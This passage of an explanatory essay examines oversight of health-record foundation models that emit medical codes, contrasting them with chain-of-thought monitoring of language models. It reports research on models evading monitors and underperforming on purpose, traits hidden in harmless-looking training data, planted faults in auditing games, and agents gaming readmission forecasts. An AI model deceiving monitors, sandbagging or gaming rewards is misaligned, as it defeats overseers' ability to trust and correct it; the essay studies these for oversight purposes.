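# Overseeing AI models that do not read or write human language

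## Models of coded health records and what can go wrong with them

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital or clinic's computer file on a patient. Part of it is prose, such as doctors' notes and discharge letters. The rest is structured data. Staff enter diagnoses and drugs as standard codes, laboratory results as numbers, and admissions and discharges with a date and time. These structured entries, in chronological order, form an event stream. An EHR foundation model is a neural network trained once on the event streams of many patients and then used for many prediction tasks, such as predicting who will die in hospital, return within a month of going home, or develop heart failure.

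Many of these models share their design with the language models behind chatbots, but they take in and produce codes instead of sentences. They are non-language models, meaning models whose inputs and outputs are codes, events, measurements or sequences. Others work on proteins, genomes, payments or sensor signals. The lack of sentences matters for oversight, which here means any way for people to find out what a model does or why, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct or stop it. Someone who oversees a chatbot can ask it to explain an answer, read the reasoning it wrote before answering, or have a second model check the text. It is not obvious how to apply any of these methods to a model that produces diagnosis codes.

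### From a chart to a string of tokens

Networks of this design work on tokens, the smallest units they take in or put out, which for a language model are mostly words and pieces of words. For a health record, developers have to decide what the tokens should be. In *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*, Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024) set out a scheme that later developers have borrowed from. They trained their model, ETHOS (Enhanced Transformer for Health Outcome Simulation), on MIMIC-IV, a research database of more than 200,000 patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019.

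An invented patient shows how the scheme works. She is 58, and her record holds five events.

| Date and time | Event | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024, 09:00 | Blood test: haemoglobin A1c (average blood sugar) | 9.1% |
| 4 March 2024, 09:02 | Blood test: creatinine (kidney function) | 1.4 mg/dL |
| 4 March 2024, 09:40 | Drug order: metformin | A10BA02 |
| 8 July 2024, 11:15 | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes with foot ulcer | E11.621 |
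| 1 December 2025, 16:30 | Admission to hospital | Emergency |

The scheme sorts the events by time, then turns each into one to seven tokens. It splits codes into meaningful parts. The drug code follows the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, in which each further character narrows the class, so A10BA02 becomes A10 (drugs for diabetes), B (those that lower blood sugar, excluding insulin) and A02 (metformin, within its chemical group). The diagnosis code follows ICD-10-CM, the American clinical version of the International Classification of Diseases, and becomes E11 (type 2 diabetes), 62 (skin complications) and 1 (foot ulcer). This split puts the token E11 in the history of every patient with type 2 diabetes, however rare the complication, so the model can apply to one such patient what it has learned from the others. Surgical and other hospital procedures get one token for each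 of the seven characters in their code.

To turn numerical results into tokens, Renc and colleagues divided the training values for each kind of measurement into ten equally large groups, or deciles. Each result becomes two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile, from Q1 (lowest) to Q10 (highest). If a haemoglobin A1c of 9.1% fell in the ninth decile and a creatinine of 1.4 in the eighth, their decile tokens would be Q9 and Q8.

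Next come the gaps. ETHOS has 13 time-gap tokens, the shortest for 5 to 15 minutes and the longest for six months. Events less than five minutes apart get none, so the two blood tests stand side by side. For gaps of more than a year the scheme repeats the six-month token as often as fits best: the 1.4 years before the admission become three of them. With the gaps in place, it deletes the timestamps. What is left of the table is this:

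> haemoglobin A1c · Q9 · creatinine · Q8 · 15 min–1 h · A10 · B · A02 · 3–6 months · E11 · 62 · 1 · 6 months · 6 months · 6 months · emergency admission

Six more tokens at the front encode facts that the database treats as fixed: sex, marital status, race, body mass index, five-year age band, and the period in which the record starts.

The compact string leaves out some of the information in the record. Every value within a decile becomes the same token, which does the most damage at the extremes, where a mildly raised result and a critical one can look identical. Long records lose more because ETHOS can process at most 2,048 tokens at once. That is enough for most patients in its data, for which *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports a median history of 337 tokens. But the longest history has 221,352 tokens, and for a patient like that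 the model can use only a small part of the record at a time.

### Encoders, time-to-event models and generators

A model's output depends on its type. An encoder turns a patient's history into a list of numbers, called a representation. For each question a hospital wants answered, someone then trains a small classifier on those numbers, using past patients whose outcome is known. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier examples, BEHRT, trained on 1.6 million patients, and Med-BERT, trained on 28 million. The task a model is trained on may differ from its eventual use. CLMBR's developers trained it on 3.4 million records to predict the next code, but it was useful for the representation it learned in the process.

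Time-to-event models estimate how long it will be until something happens. They are particularly useful for patients whose records end early because they moved away or the study ended. For these patients, we know only that the event had not happened by a certain date (statisticians call this censoring). A time-to-event model can use that partial information, whereas an ordinary yes-or-no classifier has to guess the outcome or exclude the patient. MOTOR, trained on 55 million records, is the main example.

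Generators such as ETHOS predict the next event, then the one after that, and so on. They need no labelled examples and no separate classifier for each question, because any outcome that has a token can appear in what they generate. This flexibility makes them attractive, but it also means a hospital can use a generator for questions that nobody has tested it on.

### How sampled futures become a risk figure

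Given the string above, a generator assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the string and repeats. The result is a sampled trajectory, one possible future for this patient. A second run from the same history will usually produce a different one.

To estimate the woman's risk of dying in hospital, Renc and colleagues would run ETHOS 20 times from the admission token, stopping each run when it produced either a discharge or a death. If 3 of the 20 runs ended in death, the estimated risk would be 15%. For readmission within 30 days, each run starts at discharge and ends at a new admission, at a death, or when the time-gap tokens add up to more than 30 days.

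An estimate from twenty runs can take only 21 values, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and chance plays a large part in which one comes up. If the model's true probability is 15%, the standard error is about 8 points, so a repeat could easily return 5% or 25%. More runs reduce the error but take more computing. Rare outcomes remain hard to estimate. If the model's true probability is 1%, 60 runs will contain no cases more than half the time, and the patient's forecast will then be zero.

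Longer horizons bring a subtler problem, because a run has a maximum length in tokens and may hit it before the period in question is over. Waxler and colleagues handle this with the following rule, where *τ* is the horizon:

> risk by *τ* = runs in which the event occurs by *τ* ÷ (runs in which it occurs by *τ* + runs that pass *τ* without it)

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) counts each time-gap token as the geometric midpoint of its range, so a gap of 3 to 6 months counts as √(3 × 6), or about 4.2 months. Suppose 60 runs are meant to cover two years. The event occurs in 6 of them, 44 reach two years without it, and 10 run out of tokens first. The forecast is 6/50, or 12%, rather than 6/60, or 10%. An unfinished run is counted if the event has already happened in it and discarded if it has not, which, other things being equal, raises the forecast. The paper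 acknowledges that discarding unfinished runs disproportionately removes futures dense with recorded events, which are those of people who need a lot of care.

### Curiosity, and how close these models are to patients

The last two papers both describe Curiosity, a generator from Epic Systems, the American company that leads the market for hospital record software. Early versions of the first paper call it Comet or CoMET. Its data come from Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records that 310 health systems were contributing to in August 2025. Waxler and colleagues took the records of 118 million patients from this pool, covering 115 billion events, and trained three models on them, the largest with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used the architecture of Qwen2, a language model, but started from random weights, so no text went into the training. They also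 left out notes and images. The vocabulary has 7,105 tokens and follows a scheme adapted from ETHOS. The patients were all adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years of each other, which excluded people who seldom see a doctor. The largest model generally matched or beat single-task models across 78 tasks.

The successor, by Nagarathnam and colleagues, dates from August 2026 and is much larger. It has 4.3 billion parameters and a context of 16,384 tokens, twice that of the earlier model. Its data set covers 191 million patients and now includes children. Laboratory values are sorted into 30 bands instead of ten deciles, with narrow bands at the extremes, and deaths and vital signs have separate tokens.

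As far as public statements show, no hospital yet uses Curiosity in routine care. Researchers at organisations that contribute to Cosmos have had access to it since February 2026. In August, twenty healthcare organisations were working to validate it, and Epic planned to release it as a built-in part of its record software in March 2027 (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026). Epic promises an evaluation for each workflow before daily use.

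Tests of earlier models are a weak guide to how such a release will go. According to Waxler and colleagues, Michael Wornow and colleagues reviewed more than 80 of those models and found that many had been trained on narrow data, such as one hospital's records, and that their developers had tested them on surrogate tasks that may not translate into clinical impact. Epic has 43.7% of the American acute-care market, according to Fierce Healthcare, so a feature in its software could reach a very large number of wards at once. Nagarathnam and colleagues, eleven of whose seventeen authors work at Epic, wrote in November 2026 that several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible. They add that good results on past records do not by themselves show that the simulated figures are calibrated risks for individual patients. Validation at the twenty sites may close some of those gaps by March,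 though the company's own researchers have not said that it will.

### What oversight has to catch

Anyone who judges a forecast needs two terms, AUROC and calibration. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a hundred patients a 20% risk, about twenty should have the outcome. An example with five invented patients shows how well a model can do on one measure while doing badly on the other.

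| Patient | Forecast of readmission | The same forecast, halved | Readmitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 60% | 30% | No |
| C | 40% | 20% | Yes |
| D | 20% | 10% | No |
| E | 10% | 5% | No |

Two patients came back and three did not, so there are six pairs of one patient who returned and one who didn't. Patient A ranks above B, D and E. Patient C ranks above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The forecasts in the first column add up to 2.1 expected readmissions against 2 real ones, which is about as close a match as five patients can show. Halving every forecast would leave the order and the AUROC unchanged, but the forecasts would then add up to 1.05 readmissions, about half the real number. Conversely, a model that gave all five patients 40% would get the total exactly right but have an AUROC of 0.5. With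 real data, Waxler and colleagues check calibration by sorting patients into equal-sized groups by predicted risk and comparing each group's average forecast with the share who had the event.

Wrong or miscalibrated forecasts are the most obvious failure, and a small test set can hide them. Renc and colleagues tested how well ETHOS predicted readmission to intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, using 174 cases. The AUROC was 0.667, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.402 to 0.839. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the model's true performance could be respectable or worse than chance.

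A model can also make correct predictions for a bad reason. Event streams record doctors' actions as well as the course of disease, and a doctor who suspects pancreatic cancer orders tests for it. A model that has learned the link between those orders and the later diagnosis will appear to detect the cancer early when its prediction only reflects the doctor's suspicion. Waxler and colleagues found that Curiosity flagged many patients weeks before their diagnosis, but they acknowledge that their analysis cannot distinguish early detection from a work-up already under way. Other shortcuts come from how the record is converted into a string. Diagnoses in Cosmos carry a date but no time of day, so the first Curiosity places them at the start of the visit, ahead of the tests that led to them. A forecast made from the middle of that visit would have the answer in its input. This is an example of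 label leakage, in which the input reveals the outcome through information that would be absent or useless in real use. To avoid this, the team started its diagnostic forecasts before the contents of the visit.

A model's performance can also decay after training, because its weights stay fixed while hospitals adopt new drugs, codes and habits. This dataset shift gives no warning, since the model keeps producing valid codes as fast as before. The first Curiosity study could not have detected it because it split patients into training and test groups at random rather than by date, so both groups came from the same years. The study left testing across time for later work.

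A model that does well on average over a million patients may do badly for a group that makes up two per cent of them. Waxler and colleagues did not examine subgroups. Nagarathnam and colleagues examined results for children of different ages and found, among other things, that the new model ranked patients by their risk of a sickle cell crisis less well among children than among adults. Differences by race would be harder to check, because race is unspecified in the records of nearly 26 million of the 191 million patients.

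A model can also memorise parts of individual patients' records during training. Someone who already knows a few events in an unusual record might then be able to extract other memorised events from the model, even if names have been removed.

Last, a forecast can change the care it predicts. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation of an alert that automatically called a hospital's emergency team to patients. The team went out more often, and fewer inpatients died. The alert did not come from a foundation model, and the association does not prove that it saved anyone. But suppose a system gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of death, and the team responds to its alerts, so that 10 die instead of 20. A calibration check would show that the model overstated risk by a factor of two, even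 though it was right about what would have happened without the alerts. If engineers then retrained it on the new records, it would learn that patients like these are fairly safe and stop sending the alerts that kept them safe.

The difficulty of separating forecast from treatment also affects a use that Renc and colleagues hope for, in which a doctor simulates a patient's future under drug A and under drug B and compares them. Doctors tend to give the stronger drug to sicker patients, so trajectories that follow it may look worse even where the drug helps. Nagarathnam and colleagues warn that predicting what follows a recorded change of treatment is not the same as estimating what the change would cause.

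## Readable codes, readable reasons, and the tools that need language

A model's output can be readable in three senses: each token has a definition someone can look up, an expert can read the whole output and judge whether it is plausible, or the output explains why the model produced it. A chatbot's written reasoning seems to offer all three, so people rarely distinguish them. The distinction matters for EHR foundation models because most oversight tools built for language models need written reasons, and a string of medical codes contains none.

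### One sampled future

Take the 58-year-old woman whose record ended with an emergency admission. A generator with a vocabulary like that of ETHOS might produce this future for her:

> white cell count · Q10 · creatinine · Q10 · 15 min–1 h · J01 · C · R05 · 1–3 days · A41 · 9 · death

Anyone with the code books can look up every token. Both blood results fall in the highest tenth. J01CR05, which doctors give for serious infections, is piperacillin combined with a drug that stops bacteria from breaking it down. A41.9 is sepsis from an unspecified organism. A doctor would also find the whole string believable. The woman had a foot ulcer. Ulcers become infected, infections can spread to the blood, and the kidneys often fail when that happens.

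But the doctor supplied that story. Nothing in the string links the ulcer to the sepsis. The model may have raised the probability of death because of the ulcer, or because of the repeated six-month tokens, which show a long period without recorded care, or because of the antibiotic, which doctors order when they already fear for the patient's life. Any of these would give the same tokens. Chance also played a part, since she goes home in most other runs from the same record.

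An encoder gives the doctor less to work with, since no code book defines the numbers in its representation.

### Whether trajectories explain a forecast

Waxler and colleagues make a larger claim for Curiosity, writing that medical foundation models offer "a unique form of interpretability" because clinicians and researchers can study individual trajectories to understand which events may lead to an outcome.

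A generator's risk figure is simply the share of its runs in which the outcome occurs, so anyone can check it by counting them. Unlike an ordinary classifier's figure, the runs can also show that two patients with the same 15% risk reach it by different routes, one mostly through sepsis and the other through heart failure.

Trajectories also let developers check a model's output in bulk. Waxler and colleagues had Curiosity generate 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients. It rarely produced an invalid code, and the larger versions did so less often. The futures were realistic at the population level, in that diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests, procedures and pairs of events occurred about as often as they did in the same patients' real next year. The team then gave the model the opening entries of 10,000 office visits, 10,000 emergency visits and 10,000 admissions, and compared what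 it generated for each with what happened. It did better than a simple rule that fills in the visit with the patient's own past events.

None of this explains why the model gave those events the probabilities it did. Weather forecasters also run a simulation many times and count the runs with rain, but each step in their simulation follows from equations of physics that people wrote down, so they can trace the rain back to a cause. Each step in a Curiosity run is computed from as many as a billion fitted numbers, so people can check the count of runs but can't trace an event back to a cause in the same way.

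Two of the Curiosity results show where an explanation from the model would have helped. Among patients who turned out to have one of nine rheumatic diseases, the model gave most of them at least a 10% risk of osteoarthritis at some point, whichever disease they had. Waxler and colleagues suggest this is likely because osteoarthritis is a common diagnosis for unexplained joint pain and early records are often imprecise. This is sensible medical reasoning, but the researchers had to supply it themselves. Among patients on treatment for high cholesterol, the largest model did worse than single-task models on every diagnosis the team tested, and they write that the causes remain unclear. The team could generate as many trajectories as they liked, and if trajectories were full explanations, one would expect the team to be able to use them to answer questions like these.

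### Harmless-looking data that carry a trait

Judging output by eye can also miss traits that pass from one model to another through training data, as an experiment on language models showed. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that was not a plain list of numbers and used the rest to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

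In another version of the experiment, the team started with a model they had made broadly malicious by training it on insecure computer code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The copy still gave harmful answers to innocent questions almost 10% of the time, while the original model, before any of this training, never did. The team also had language models search the number lists for the hidden trait, but they could not reliably find it.

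The trait can pass because teacher and student start with the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step towards the teacher's output, on any data, cannot move such a student away from the teacher in its other behaviour. When the two started from different base models, the trait generally did not pass. The proof does not involve language, and the team reproduced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student trained only to copy some meaningless extra outputs of its teacher, on images of random noise, got more than half of the real test digits right. The effect looks more fragile in later work. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training mostly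 stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too.

The danger arises when someone trains one model on another's output, not when a doctor reads a single forecast, since the numbers have no such effect on human readers. Synthetic patient records are attractive because real ones are confidential. Suppose an EHR model underestimates the risks for some group of patients, a researcher uses it to generate synthetic records, and a hospital fine-tunes its own copy of the same model on them. The fault could pass to the hospital's copy through records in which a clinician would find nothing wrong, perhaps even records of other diseases. This is an extrapolation from the proof and from experiments on language and digits. The effect requires a shared starting network, but this limits the risk only somewhat, because foundation models are meant for many people to build on.

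### Chain-of-thought monitoring

A chain of thought is the written reasoning a language model produces before its answer. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually a second language model, reads it and flags anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this should work. First, inside a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can get back to the first layer only through a token the model has just produced. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. Second, people can read that text, because the model learned to write from human writing and so tends to use words the way people do.

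Korbak and colleagues do not claim that the text is complete, since a model can keep some of its reasoning internal and write only the harmless part. Their argument covers tasks too hard for a model to do without writing. For easier tasks, it relies on the model's tendency to think out loud, which could change.

To find out how well monitoring works, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations spread over 24 environments. They follow three designs:

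- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

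*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score, called g-mean², as the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every true case but scores 0 because it clears no innocent ones.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more compute also improved its performance faster when it could see the reasoning. The clearest failure was in a test of whether reasoning about flattery shows up in the text, where OpenAI found very low monitorability.

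Someone who oversees an EHR model is permanently in the weaker position of having only outputs to go on. An encoder writes nothing before its answer. The first premise partly holds for a generator, which feeds its tokens back into its first layer, as a chatbot does, so later events in a run depend on earlier ones. The second premise fails. A language model's reasoning is readable because the model imitates reasoning that people wrote down, whereas event streams record what clinicians did. Clinicians explain their thinking in the notes, which the first Curiosity's developers left out.

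*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) helps assess whether a monitor could treat the sampled trajectory as the chain of thought. It measures the value of reading the reasoning by how much more accurate a monitor is than one that sees only the prompt, and it shows that success depends critically on the reasoning carrying information about the output that is not in the prompt. The risk figure is computed from the trajectories, but the patient's record and the model's weights already determine the model's true probability. All the trajectories add about the figure is whether sampling error made it too high or too low, for instance by turning a true 15% into 10% or 20%.

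The first half of the intervention design also works here. A researcher can add an order for a pancreas scan to a patient's record and measure how much the cancer forecast changes. With a language model, the researcher would then search the reasoning for a mention of the scan, but this model writes no reasoning to search. The experiment is still useful because it can establish that the order raised the forecast. However, it can only test influences that somebody thought of, whereas a chain of thought sometimes reveals one that nobody suspected.

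### Opaque serial depth

The argument that long reasoning must pass through text depends on a network's design. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) try to quantify this dependence in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, counting operations that can run in parallel as one step. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that does not pass through a step people can read. The definition allows any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Nobody can search all of those circuits for the shallowest, so the figures in practice are upper bounds.

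The paper's small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which takes 4. The output multiplies (1 step) and adds in pairs (2 steps), which takes 3. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, the same method gives a depth of 4,490 for the smallest version analysed and 11,662 for the largest.

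How fast the depth grows depends on the design. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of values the network holds for each token, *T* the number of tokens, and *C* the number of reasoning steps before the answer. The table omits constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer in which every token is readable | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
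| Transformer that reasons in unreadable internal states | *L* × *C* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that it can read and rewrite | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

Which row an EHR generator belongs in depends on whether medical codes count as readable, and that is not obvious. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict rule. The model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material that people can understand, it must not have gained new tokens outside that material, and nobody may have altered it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Understandable material here includes computer code, data files and images, so a stream of billing codes and laboratory bands arguably qualifies.

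The answer makes an enormous difference. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation, where *d* is the width of the network and *S* the length of the sequence:

> depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

A hypothetical EHR generator has 28 layers, a width of 2,048 and a sequence of 8,192 tokens. If medical codes count as readable, its depth is 28 × (44 + 13 + 17), or 2,072. If they do not, the opaque path runs through every token of the trajectory, and a 500-token future has a depth of about a million.

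Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the readable step alone. Medical codes fail this test, for the reasons the woman's trajectory showed. They also concede that a readable step is only a snapshot of part of the computation. A chain of thought can be more than that because language models often imitate written human reasoning, but their measure of depth does not capture this. So a low depth for an EHR generator would be true but not very reassuring. It would mean that the model does little hidden work between one code and the next, but we still wouldn't know what that work consists of.

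Language models may be losing some of their advantage here. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when testers told it to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection. According to the news site Forkast, a measure of how far the model can control its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear but think a deeper design may be an important part of it. OpenAI found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and its evidence comes largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitors.

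### Asking the model about itself

OpenAI tried a simpler tool, which was to ask its models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. The questions made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned little the first time. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought behind it. From these preliminary results, OpenAI concludes that the models are not forthcoming in their answers to the user, though they reveal more in their reasoning.

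For such an answer to be useful, the model has to understand the question, and its answer has to depend on what happened inside it. The OpenAI result casts some doubt on whether even chatbots meet the second condition. EHR models do not meet the first. For example, no token in Curiosity's vocabulary can express a question about its own forecast. A person can instead change the record, such as by making the patient ten years younger, and run the model again. This is an experiment whose result the person has to interpret, though people sometimes describe it as asking the model a question.

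A hospital could attach a chatbot that explains the forecasts in fluent English. But unless the chatbot has some access to the forecaster's internal states, its explanations will be guesses about another model, much like a doctor's guesses about the woman's sepsis. Researchers have built tools that turn activations, the numbers a network computes internally, into text, and these tools at least start from the network's internal states.

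### Instructions and refusals

Chatbot developers rely heavily on written rules. They train a model to follow instructions and to recognise and decline harmful requests. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. These methods assume that a request contains at least some clue to its purpose and that the model can act on that clue.

An EHR model receives a patient's history but no information about who wants the forecast or why. A discharge nurse planning follow-up visits and an insurer trying to avoid expensive customers would enter the same tokens and get the same number. The model also cannot decline a case it is unfit for. The first Curiosity was trained only on adults' records, but it would still generate a forecast from a child's record. A hospital also cannot tell the model to disregard race. It can remove the race token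 from the input, but other entries in the record may carry much of the same information.

The rules therefore have to be in the software and contracts around the model. Epic already limits access to Cosmos data, and the applications built on it, to health systems that contribute data, according to Waxler and colleagues. Software could also reject patients outside the training population, or hide outcomes that nobody has validated. Users can't get past such controls with clever wording, as they might with a trained refusal. But the controls are imprecise, because a rule about who may log in would admit both the nurse and a colleague in the same hospital who wants the forecast for a bad purpose.

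### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. Testers red-team a chatbot mostly by talking to it, trying different wordings, role-play and long exchanges until it produces something it should not. They can usually recognize a bad answer when they see it.

Testers can't vary the wording of a forecaster's input, but they can give it strange records, with contradictory codes, impossible sequences or a rare disease at an unusual age. Recognizing a bad output is harder. A tester can see that instructions for making a poison are dangerous by reading them, but can't tell from a forecast of 15% whether the right figure is 15% or 40%. Checking the forecast requires outcomes from real patients, or at least a second record that should get the same forecast.

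Some of the more demanding methods for overseeing language models transfer better than the simple ones to models that don't use language. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes increasingly demanding stress tests for chain-of-thought monitoring. In the first, a plain prompt tells the model to do a forbidden task without getting caught. The next uses a carefully optimised prompt, and after that researchers fine-tune the model to get better at doing so. The prompts don't work on a model that reads codes instead of human language, but fine-tuning works on any network.

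The same proposal recommends auditing games, in which one team plants a known fault in a model and another team must find and explain it. These could suit EHR models. One team might train a copy of a forecaster to understate risk whenever a certain rare code appears in the history, and give the auditors the model and a set of test patients. Because the first team knows what the fault is, the game would measure how well the auditors' methods work without anyone having to recognise a bad forecast by eye. The auditors would have fewer tools than with a chatbot, whose chain of thought they could read.

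### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output because people cannot read it all. This assumes the judge can distinguish good output from bad by reading it. More capable judges tend to do this better. OpenAI found that larger models, and reasoning models given more effort, generally made better monitors.

This tool appears at first to need the least adaptation. Software can replace each code with its official description, and a language model can then read a trajectory as a list of events. It could pick out an operation on a hip that had already been removed, or a drug ordered three days after the patient's death. This would usefully automate the doctor's plausibility check and apply it to more trajectories than any doctor could read.

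This kind of judging fails on anything that depends on frequency. If a model correctly gives an odd complication a 1% chance, about one run in a hundred should contain it, and a judge that marked that run down for being odd would be penalising accuracy. Real records are also untidy. Patients miss appointments, clerks choose the nearest code and doctors order tests out of habit. A judge that learned medicine largely from textbooks and articles might prefer a tidier trajectory, in which the right test leads to the right diagnosis and the right drug. The Waxler team's comparison of generated and real event rates avoids this problem because it uses what happened to the patients as its standard.

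A single risk figure gives the judge even less to evaluate than a trajectory does. The judge could tell from the record alone that a forecast of 15% should be 25% only if it were the better forecaster, and in that case the hospital should use it to make the forecasts instead. The judge also has no more access to the forecaster's reasons than a human reader has, whether it grades a trajectory or a figure.

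### How much is lost

Hospitals arguably lose little here, because these tools address a danger that EHR models do not pose. Researchers monitor chains of thought mainly to catch deliberate misbehavior, such as cheating on a task or sabotaging users' work. A model trained to predict the next event in a record has no instructions to disobey, is not rewarded for reaching a goal, and has no evident way to plan a deception or gain from one. Even the people most worried about opaque reasoning make roughly this distinction. Sheffield and colleagues advise companies to leave models that are not general-purpose out of their depth reports, and Redwood Research limits its proposal to systems that can do a variety of tasks such as mathematics, coding and writing.

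The reply is convincing about deception in the models that exist now, but less so about ordinary mistakes. Korbak and colleagues note that a chain of thought can also reveal that a model passed a test through memorisation or a fault in the test. OpenAI's evaluations include tasks about bias and neutral tasks with no misbehaviour to find. The faults that matter in a hospital are similar. A language model that predicted pancreatic cancer because a doctor had already ordered the scan might well write so in its reasoning. A forecaster that relies on the same clue leaves no such record, so its developers have to suspect the clue before they can test for it.

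The reply also depends on a person reviewing the forecast before it affects the patient, which may not always happen. Fierce Healthcare's report on Epic's plans for 2026 covers an agent platform and automated workflows alongside the Cosmos-based predictions. An agent here is a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. Suppose an agent books follow-up calls for every patient whose risk of readmission is above 10%, and the forecaster gives 3% to a group of patients whose true risk is 20%. The agent will book no calls for them, because 3% is below the threshold. However good it is, a monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought will miss the error, because the agent's reasoning is correct given the 3% figure, and the forecaster that produced the figure wrote no reasoning to check.

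If a hospital rewards an agent for lowering predicted readmissions, the agent could also learn to place orders that lower the prediction without helping patients. Chain-of-thought monitors sometimes catch this kind of cheating, provided the agent reasons about it in writing.

How closely the two models work together also matters. Sheffield and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about image generators attached to chatbots, partly because the generator usually comes in only at the last step and is not part of a tight loop that improves the chatbot's reasoning. An agent that simulates a patient's future under several drugs, reads the results, changes the plan and simulates again would be in such a loop. As long as only codes and risk figures pass between the models, people can log the exchange and look up what was in it. They lose that ability too if developers connect the models more directly,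 so that the language model takes in an encoder's internal representation.

A change in training could undermine the reply even with no agent involved. Today's generators learn by imitating real records, which ties each code to its ordinary meaning. If developers then rewarded a generator for accurate final forecasts, regardless of the codes it produced along the way, those codes could become a private working memory. The token for a foot ulcer might then appear in a trajectory because it helped the later computation, without implying that the patient would ever have one. Sheffield and colleagues allow for this kind of drift in ordinary language models, whose tokens still count as readable under their rule even if training has made the text hard to follow. A reader would at least notice if a chatbot's prose turned strange, but a stream of valid medical codes could change its meaning and still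 look like a patient's record.

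## Translating codes and internal states into language

If a model's codes carry no reasons, developers could try to get some by translation. They could put the patient's record into words before the model sees it, have a chatbot narrate the forecast afterwards, or turn the model's activations into text. Any of these would restore oversight if four things were true:

1. The translation is text that people can read.
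2. It is accurate about whatever it describes.
3. What it describes includes the model's route to the forecast, and not just the patient.
4. When it is wrong, an overseer can find out.

### Records in words

Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, replaced medical codes with their descriptions and gave the result to a language model. For the 58-year-old woman with the foot ulcer, the model would receive roughly this, with each entry on its own line:

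> haemoglobin A1c (%) 9.1 · creatinine (mg/dL) 1.4 · metformin · type 2 diabetes mellitus with foot ulcer · emergency admission

The language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converts the text into a long list of numbers, and a logistic regression (a formula that weights the numbers and adds them up) turns those into a predicted risk. The team trained one regression for each of the 15 tasks in EHRSHOT, a benchmark built on the records of 6,739 Stanford patients. The tasks include predicting readmission within 30 days, abnormal blood results and new diagnoses such as pancreatic cancer. The team compared this approach with CLMBR-T-Base, a specialised model that reads codes and was trained on 2.57 million records from the same hospital system. For an outside test, they predicted death, hospitalisation and 23 diseases among 387,464 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. They also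 included an older method, gradient-boosted decision trees, which used counts of the codes in each record.

| Model | Average AUROC, EHRSHOT | Average AUROC, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on text | 0.769 | 0.751 |
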